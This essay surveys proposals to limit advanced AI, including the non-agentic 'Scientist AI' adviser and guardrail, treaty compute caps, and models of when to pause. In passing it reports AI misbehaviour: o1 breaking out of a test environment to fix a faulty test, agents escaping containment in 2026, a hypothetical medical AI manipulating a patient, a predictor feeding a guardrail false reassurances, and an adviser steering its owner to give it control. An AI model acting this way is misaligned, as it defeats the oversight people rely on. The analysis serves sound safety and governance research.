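In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) called on governments to set indefinite limits on the computing power used to train a model and on how fast the model runs. He predicted that people could still have "nearly all of the benefits we really want from AI". He has since focused on systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. People could keep self-driving cars and chatbots that only answer questions, since each lacks at least one of the three.

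### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed design for a general adviser, called "Scientist AI". It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient will improve on a new drug. The world model has two explanations for earlier recoveries: the drug works, which it considers 70 percent likely, or the patients were recovering anyway. If the first is right, this patient has an 80 percent chance of improving, and if the second is right, 40 percent. The inference machine weights each prediction by the probability of its theory:

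0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

The doctor gets an answer of 68 percent and can ask about the reasoning behind it. A real system could not list every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the sum.

Bengio and colleagues think such a system could help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. To help scientists, it would recommend the experiment whose result rival theories disagree about most. In the drug example, giving the drug to more patients would reveal little, so the system would distinguish between the two explanations by recommending a trial with a comparison group, which people would still have to run.

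*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the design. First, software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. "Red is the best colour" becomes a record that a particular person said so. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. The model can then learn why people say things without learning to imitate them.

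Next, a Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges each one before giving an overall answer.

A guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. If answering would raise the chance of some harm from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the odds would rise about tenfold. A system with a hypothetical limit of fivefold would withhold the answer.

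The most important rule is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A comment in the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* illustrates the reason with a hypothetical medical AI that chooses its report for the effect on the patient, and eliminates a disease by terrifying the patient to death. That system only gives advice, but it behaves like an agent because it selects its words for their consequences. The rule also prevents developers from choosing between two versions of the Predictor by checking which one's advice had turned out better.

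### How strong the safety argument is

The 2026 paper proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. In simplified form:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ share that are dangerous × factor by which training raises that share

The share is the fraction of dangerous Predictors among all possible Predictors that score about equally well in training. To use invented numbers, if one in a billion were dangerous and training made them a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that the real share is tiny, because a Predictor would have to give the guardrail many coordinated false reassurances to cause serious harm. They also argue that nothing in training would favour Predictors that do this. Both claims are plausible, but the proof depends on them and experiments have not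 yet confirmed them.

The proof also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that somebody builds around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, an accurate adviser could be worth much less to its users than an agent that does the work.

### What exists so far

LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI. It grew out of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for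 a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada. The sum is large for a nonprofit, but it is less than half of one percent of Anthropic's spending commitments for the next 12 months.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The 2026 paper lists what the software for rewriting training data must do but does not give a finished method.

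LawZero's published experiments use other developers' models. In one, researchers disturbed a model's internal calculations at one sentence in a text and asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use one of these types of disturbance in training, a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. This is useful safety research, but it does not test whether Scientist AI would work. Scientist AI is less ready than the substitutes for CFCs were in 1987.

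### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern argues that AI agents will outcompete tools that only advise, for two reasons. One is economic. People want results, and advice is only a step towards them. Someone using Google Maps wants to get somewhere and would rather not drive. A person who has to approve each step also slows the work down, and this delay matters more as AI gets faster. If an AI spends nine hours on a task and a person spends one hour checking and carrying out its advice, removing the person saves 10 percent of the time. If a better AI needs only six minutes and the person still takes an hour, removing the person saves 91 percent.

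The person may also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern says, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess suits machines unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A patient deciding whether to have an operation, by contrast, may have good reasons to reject the option with the best odds.

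Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. If a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, finding that temperature to within a degree takes on the order of 1,000 tests at random temperatures. An AI that chooses its own tests can start at 500 degrees, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional level at the board game Go by learning to predict human moves, but became better than any person only after playing against itself.

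Much of what Gwern counts as action happens inside the computer, such as choosing which part of a sentence to focus on or which examples to study next. A ban on pursuing goals in the outside world need not forbid these choices, and Scientist AI could recommend the 500-degree test as well as an agent could. It would learn more slowly, because somebody has to run each test and the Predictor could be trained on the results only in a later round. Agency is therefore useful for learning, but the learning argument does not rule out a good adviser.

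In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that, in principle, even a superhuman AI need not be an agent. They still expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous, because human oversight is slow and expensive. Google has an interest in that outcome because it sells AI agents, but its competitors are also betting on autonomous systems.

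The report also questions whether a pure adviser would be safe. An AI whose goal is to make accurate predictions has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer users towards easy questions. Bengio and colleagues answer that their Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and isn't rewarded when its later predictions come true. That removes the incentive as long as developers keep training it this way, but a company losing customers to a rival would be tempted to start training its AI on how its advice had worked out.

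### What a ban on agents would forgo

Agents can now complete projects that would take people months. Genewein and colleagues give examples such as moving a 500,000-line program called Bun to a different programming language and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that carries out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. The similarly named Scientist AI, by contrast, is meant to advise without acting.

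| Task | What the agent did | What an adviser could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Bun to a new language | Finished in under two weeks | Translate passages for programmers to assemble and test |
| Securing Linux | Found and confirmed the flaws, and drafted fixes | Point out suspicious code |
| Designing proteins | Chose targets' binding sites, ran the design tools and ranked the results | Recommend sites and tools |
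| Machine-learning research | Wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop | Suggest hypotheses and experiments |

If AI only gave advice, people would have to do the remaining work themselves. Assuming a pace of 200 lines an hour, a programmer would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to read Bun's code. A careful company might want someone to read the code even when using an agent, in which case the agent would save less time. The loss from using an adviser instead of an agent would probably be smallest in mathematics, where the written answer is the product and a proof checker can confirm it.

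Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of what customers will pay for agents. If coding agents accounted for all of the jump in sales after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, they brought in about two-thirds of sales by the end of that jump. The true share could be lower, because some new customers probably wanted a chatbot, or higher, because some earlier sales also came from agents.

Sales of AI agents overstate what customers would lose under a ban, because customers could still use an AI that only advises. If a programmer values an agent at $200 a month and an adviser at $80, they would lose $120 a month. Most individuals would lose far less, since half of the users surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued all their AI tools together at about $11 a month or less. A ban would therefore fall mainly on programmers and the companies that employ them, who have more influence than the average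 user and more reason to resist.

### How an adviser becomes an agent

A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent. The program gives the model a goal, prompts it for a command, runs the command and returns the result to the model, repeating these steps until the task is done. This would work even with a system that only estimates probabilities. The program could request the probability that each of three commands would achieve the goal, receive estimates of 20, 45 and 70 percent, run the third command, and repeat.

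In 2024 Aguirre noted that developers could turn language models into agents with a "wrapper", and estimated a 90 percent chance that combining known techniques would produce AI that matched people's agency.

An AI adviser might also recommend that its owner let it act. *Tools want to become agents*, an online post, points out that a tool asked for the best plan will consider every resource its owner has, including the AI itself. The best plan may put the AI in charge of carrying it out. The owner could refuse, but would be turning down the option the adviser had identified as most effective.

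Others doubt that developers can build a pure adviser. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that training AI to solve harder problems makes it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. But OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding success, which Scientist AI's design is meant to avoid, so the example is weak evidence about whether that design would fail.

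A few lines of code can turn an AI that only advises into one that acts. Earlier substitutes were harder to convert back. Switching a refrigerator from HFC-134a to CFCs, for example, takes more than a software change. A closer parallel is the American drivers who put leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded, despite filler inlets designed to prevent it.

A ban on agents would therefore have to control how people use advisers as well as how developers train them. Companies could keep their models on their own servers and cut off customers who seemed to be running them in a loop. That would not work for models that anyone can download, so governments would have to restrict those too, and people would lose some of the benefits that advisers were supposed to preserve.

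Another option is to require a person to approve every action. An agent might take 1,000 actions a day, and at 30 seconds each, approving them would take more than eight hours. People with that job would soon start approving actions without reading them. Gwern sees signs that this was already happening to the pilots who oversee American military drones.

If a ban held for some years and then failed, advisory models built in the meantime could make the result worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that good planning models would give agents a head start whenever somebody built those agents. It considers speeding up work on agents so that they arrive before the planning models get too good. That would bring the danger sooner to reduce it, which is a bad choice for anyone who thinks a ban could last. But the warning applies to any restriction that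 leaves the main components in place, as the 1994 deal with North Korea left its reactor in place.

### Guarding agents instead of banning them

If companies build agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It could check each action before it happens, estimate the chance of harm and block anything too risky. The agent in the last example would then need much less supervision. If the guardrail blocked 1 percent of its 1,000 daily actions, a person could spend five minutes reviewing each of the ten blocked actions and finish in under an hour.

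In this role, Scientist AI makes agents safer to use rather than substituting for them. A rule that allowed agents only with an approved guardrail would forgo much less of their benefit than a ban would, and AI companies would have less reason to fight it. LawZero seems to be heading in this direction. Its first product will be a guardrail, and it says its current research includes agentic extensions of Scientist AI.

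The guardrail would have to be very good, because the agents it checks may be more capable than it is and the safety proof does not cover honest mistakes. An agent that tries many ways of doing a task could also stumble on a harmful one whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

A good guardrail would probably need a lot of computing power, and Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate as it gets more. A treaty that capped training at 10^24 operations, as Scher and colleagues propose, would stop both LawZero from training a large version and OpenAI from training a new agent. Governments that wanted a powerful adviser as a substitute would need a treaty that distinguished advisers from agents, and inspectors who could check how a model had been trained as well as how much computing power it had used.

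## Slower development: what a delay gives up

Specialised systems and AI advisers would each replace only part of what frontier models do. Other proposals would let people have the whole technology, but later. A delay gives up less than a ban because the benefits eventually arrive, and people can keep using existing models in the meantime.

How much less a delay gives up than a ban depends on whether progress would have levelled off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's models are worth 100 a year, and that better ones would raise this by 30 a year for five years and then stop improving, at 250. A five-year halt would lose 750 in total, all of it within nine years, while a ban would lose 150 every year from the fifth year on. If progress would never have levelled off, the world would stay five years behind after the halt unless developers caught up. Anyone who died during the halt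 would lose as much as they would under a ban.

### Proposals to halt or slow down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. A government could build that capacity without deciding to use it.

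AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with rules that the United States could adopt by itself. The economist Li Gan describes several of them in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). One would cap the existential risk that each company may create at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. Another would reserve at least 70 percent of a company's computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

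The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is much stricter. It has three levels.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring needed |

The cap is low even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from the start of that year, took about four times as much computing power as the agreement would allow. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre.

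The agreement would also prohibit research that could help people evade monitoring and research on algorithms that would otherwise soon defeat the cap. Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, cites estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs ten times the permitted amount would fit under the cap in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

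Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce the restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. That small number will help enforcement less as AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would have drawbacks beyond the capabilities it forgoes. The United States would lose its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that plans with smaller drawbacks would leave a way around the limits. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. They list the drawbacks without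 measuring them, so their reply will persuade people who already put the risk at 10 percent or more, but someone who puts it at one in a thousand would need to know how large the forgone benefit is.

### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the restrictions. They suggest lifting them once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build superintelligence.

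In a July 2026 paper, Finke looked at eight earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement. None specifies what would end the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early. Finke then rated several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states free to decide | Precedent |
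|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but it could arrive without AI having become safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A condition based on incidents could be manipulated, since anyone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident. A condition based on safety progress comes closest to what governments care about, but experts would have to judge that progress, and they disagree.

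Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development safely. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

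The two plans have opposite defaults. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the halt continues until people show that development is safe, so the forgone benefit has no upper limit. Under Finke's plan, the halt ends after at most seven years if people disagree, whether or not anyone has solved the safety problem.

### Getting more out of existing models

The benefits of AI would keep growing during a halt, because people are still putting existing models to use. Between March and July 2026, the value of AI tools to American consumers rose only because more people were using them.

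In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons why AI products take time to spread. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to test them in the real world to find failures they can learn from. Many people also don't want companies to test products on them. Programmers seem to have been less hesitant, since Anthropic's sales grew quickly after its coding agents improved.

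Slow adoption makes the losses from a halt look smaller than they are, because many of them come later. Suppose a new model would be worth 30 a year once everyone who could benefit from it was using it. If they all adopted it immediately, a two-year halt would forgo 60 in the first two years. If adoption took ten years, the same halt would forgo only 27 in the first five years, but still 60 in the end. Slow adoption reduces the total only if companies use the halt to reorganise their work around existing models and can then adopt new ones faster.

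Falling prices also help existing abilities spread. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to get 75 percent on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

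A strict halt would slow this decline in price, because much of it depends on better chips and on research that lets small models match older, larger ones. The draft agreement would track all new AI chips and ban much of the research, though developers could still train small models with approved methods. At Epoch's rate, a use that becomes worthwhile only after the price falls 100-fold would be less than two years away. If a halt slowed the decline to twofold a year, which is a guess, it would be almost seven years away. The research limits that keep a cap effective therefore also reduce what people can get from existing models.

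### Forty years against 1,400

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

Its simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. Writing x for the probability of that, launching increases life expectancy if

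(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, that risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life also became twice as good, it would be 67 percent.

This first model counts against a permanent ban, but most proposals are for a delay. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall while people wait, and treats everyone as having a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year and miss a successful launch. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

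| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If the research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths during the delay, and if it is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk. In the middle column, the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, whatever the starting risk.

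The model assumes too high a death rate, so it greatly overstates how many deaths a delay of a few years would cause. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in the model. Most people are not yet old, so most deaths among people alive today are decades away. If the formula uses 0.75 percent, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

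Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, or who value each additional year of life less than the one before. These preferences usually lengthen the best wait, but not enough to overturn the main result. The best date also differs between people, because someone old or ill has more reason to want an early launch than someone young and comfortable.

### Fast first, then a pause

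In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can, from a deliberate pause before using it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of tractable problems.

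If that is right, a month's pause just after AGI arrives improves safety more than a month's pause at any other time. In many of the scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months or years. In some, it is even worth speeding up development to reach this period sooner. Bostrom's slogan for the policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. A strict international ban might become permanent. Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by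 itself when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so it could not last long.

### Objections to the trade

The 97 percent result is harder to accept if the deaths are certain. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore assigns the same value to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as to killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for another 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would refuse to kill about 7.8 billion of the world's 8 billion people for the sake of the other 240 million. The original gamble is arguably worse, because if it failed there would be nobody left to have children or rebuild. The timing model has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a 19 percent risk is equivalent to killing almost one person in five.

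Bostrom presents the 97 percent as a result about life expectancy and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One could also reasonably argue that killing people on purpose is worse than exposing everyone to a shared risk, but anyone who does accepts that expected years of life are not all that matters.

The 2026 paper also leaves out people who have not been born. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts them and finds that safety easily outweighs speed. If humanity could settle nearby galaxies, each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives, even on a cautious estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years, and extinction would forfeit all of that time. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of at least 10 million years, which is one percent of a billion. In the 2026 timing model,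 by contrast, even a ten-year delay would be far too long for the same reduction, because about 22 percent of people would die during it.

The two papers are consistent, because Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed. The dispute is about whose lives count, and most people probably give some weight to both existing people and future generations. Even a little concern for future generations favours a longer delay, because there could be so many of them.

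The case for safety in *Astronomical Waste* is less clear when the danger comes from AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the galaxies empty, but AI systems that replaced humanity might settle them. If their lives were as worthwhile as human ones, someone who wanted only to maximise the number of good lives would have much less reason to delay AI development. Nobody knows whether AI systems would have worthwhile lives, or any experiences at all.

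In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future people and chose to publish this half of the analysis first. He also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but a plausible one. Bostrom's own example, that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, lends it some support.

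Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. This objection holds even if the life expectancy calculations are correct, just as a patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right about the odds. But the analogy also weakens Häggström's objection. A surgeon can treat one patient and leave another alone, whereas a decision to build superintelligence or to delay it would be imposed on many people who disagreed, including, in the case of delay, some who would die waiting.

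### An early month and a late month

Gan models timing in more detail. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts at virtually all mental work, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. A laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and the laboratory divides it among customers, research on more capable models and safety research.

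Keeping the current model in use adds risk every month. Each advance to a stronger model adds more, however slowly the laboratory makes it. A pause prevents the risk from advances, but the current model continues to add risk. Each month of safety research at the usual pace reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent.

Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. AI researchers typically put the chance at 5 to 10 percent in surveys. A lower figure would make each month of pause less valuable but would not change when the value becomes negative.

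To add up danger over time, Gan uses a running total, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A total of 1.386 corresponds to 75 percent. The value of pausing for a month is then

reduction in later danger × danger still ahead − danger of running the current model

The pause is worthwhile if its value is positive. At the start, almost all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe, so the value is about 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. At the end, the current model alone adds 0.60 a month, and almost no later danger is left to reduce. The value falls to zero at month 15.9. If the laboratory gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, which slows safety research, the value turns negative at month 14.8. If it moves its capability research to safety, a pause remains useful until month 16.7.

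These dates fall late in the 18 months because three-quarters of the danger comes after month 15, when capability rises fastest. A full-year pause at the start that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

Gan also calculates what customers would give up if governments promised to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year. In one plan, the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research for 7.5 months, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. By then it has more computing power, so the same research takes a smaller share. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years, but only 4.1 percent over five. The remaining chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

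Customers lose more under the plan if safety research might be less productive than Gan assumes. If governments can be sure only that productivity will be at least 69 percent of that level, customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the five-year value. If that guaranteed minimum is below 57 percent, no plan can keep both promises. Gan counts only lost services, not people who die before better AI can help them. Unlike the draft agreement, the plan also takes existing models away from customers for a time.

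### When to pause

Gan's advice seems to contradict Bostrom's partly because they start counting from different points. Gan's "early" pause begins when AI can already automate software engineering, by which time the world has moved quickly towards very capable systems. Bostrom does not define AGI precisely, and it could arrive at the beginning of Gan's 18 months or near the end.

They also make different assumptions about the pause. In Bostrom's basic model, the danger comes when people launch the system, so holding it back for study is safe, whereas Gan counts the danger of operating the current model. Bostrom recognises, though, that AI just short of AGI might make the world more dangerous, and in that case prefers a shorter pause.

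Gan tests Bostrom's idea that safety research becomes more productive later. Even if it becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is still the beginning. The best time moves to month 9.2 only if half of what researchers learn at the beginning also becomes useless for the final models. Waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately. This is a small improvement, though studying a finished system could make safety research more than three times as productive.

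A late pause also requires someone to recognise the right moment to stop and keep control of the system. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments should stop well before that point. The agents' escape from containment in 2026 is a reason to doubt that a laboratory could safely hold a more capable system while researchers study it.

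Waiting could also make a halt much harder to enforce and much more disruptive. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to other countries that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it. If they could not trust the monitoring, their last resort would be to switch off the chips, and people would lose the existing models that a halt today would let them keep.

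## Sharing AI's benefits with countries that accept limits

A halt would also bind countries that have no frontier developers. Some advocates of international limits hope to win these countries over with benefit sharing, which means giving them AI resources, access to advanced AI or income from it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe what governments and companies could share. Much of it would be ordinary development aid, but they note that access to the benefits could depend on joining a safety agreement.

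### Resources, access and profits

Sharing resources means giving countries what they need to build AI: computing power, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods. Advanced chips are scarce, so sharing computing power leaves less for the giver's own developers. It is also risky, since a country that can train a useful model may be able to train a dangerous one. A giver that provides computing power through the cloud can monitor its use and cut customers off, but it has little control over chips it has already shipped. One resource is often of little use without the others. A country needs engineers to make use of chips, for example, but the people it trains may leave. By one count, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

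Sharing access lets people use finished models without building their own. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, or governments could subsidise the price. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and withdraw access at any time, but it loses both powers if it lets people download the model.

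Sharing profits means passing on some of the money AI earns, through taxes, company shares or donations. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, but companies have little reason to hand it over. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit arm. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors.

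| What the giver shares | Cost to the giver | Leverage it keeps | Risk of spreading dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power through the cloud | High | Can cut off users | Moderate, if it can check what they run |
| Chips and training methods | High | Little after delivery | High |
| Models on the giver's servers | Low to moderate | Can filter or withdraw them | Low to moderate |
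| Downloadable models | Low once the model exists | None after release | High for a very capable model |
| Profits | The sum it pays | Can stop future payments | Low, though money can buy chips |

### Paying followers and persuading leaders

Governments might try to strike two different bargains. Countries that don't yet develop frontier AI could agree not to start, in return for a share of the benefits. Or the United States and China could agree to limit their own development.

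Most countries would give up little by promising not to train frontier models, because they could not afford to. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power for one training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates have more to give up, because they have companies that were pursuing frontier AI at the start of 2025.

For countries like these, the form of the payment matters. Suppose that trying to reach the frontier costs a country 20, that success is worth 100, and that its chance of success is 10 percent. Its expected gain is only 10, less than the cost, so it stays out. If a leading country shares technology that raises the chance to 30 percent, the expected gain rises to 30, and trying becomes worthwhile by a margin of 10. A payment of 15 on condition that the country stays out would exceed that margin and give it reason not to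 try. These numbers are invented, but Dennis and colleagues cite research warning that sharing technology with a country that is behind can draw it into a race.

Payment is much less promising for the countries that lead in AI. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial, lasting rise in economic growth. If better models would have raised annual growth by half a percentage point in a $30 trillion economy, the United States would be forgoing about $750 billion a year after five years of a halt. Other countries, excluding China, produce roughly $65 trillion a year in total, so compensating the United States would take more than 1 percent of those countries' income, and China would presumably want compensation too. The United Nations target for foreign aid is 0.7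 percent of national income, and only five of 31 rich countries exceeded it in 2023.

The sum would be much smaller under Acemoglu's cautious forecast, in which all of AI is worth about $200 billion a year to the American economy after a decade. Other countries could in principle pay that, but they could not replace the military and diplomatic advantage that a leading country expects from staying ahead.

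The leading countries cannot pay each other to accept limits either, since equal payments in both directions cancel. They can instead offer each other restraint, which reduces the danger to both. Sharing AI's benefits could still help by reducing the loss from coming second, which made a joint pause easier to sustain in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The loser would have to believe the winner would still share after winning.

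*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a proposal for American policy, argues that ordinary benefits would probably not be enough to persuade China to accept limits. It distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which changes it. If China stopped its most advanced work in return for money or limited access, the United States could later break the agreement and keep sole control of a powerful technology. China might therefore want a say in how the United States develops and uses its most advanced models in return for giving up its own programme.

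### Proposals that attach conditions

*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists several ways to share AI models while keeping a lead. The United States could offer models one to three generations behind its best, narrow models for a field such as healthcare, or access that it monitors and can revoke. It could also limit how fast the models run, or provide computing power that can run existing models but not train new ones.

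Each side could make its promises more believable by leaving something valuable with a third party, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. The two sides could also move in small, reversible steps. China might stop its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. North Korea kept the same option under the 1994 deal.

Other designs are mainly for countries behind the frontier. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, December 2025) combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety", so the arrangement includes limits from the start.

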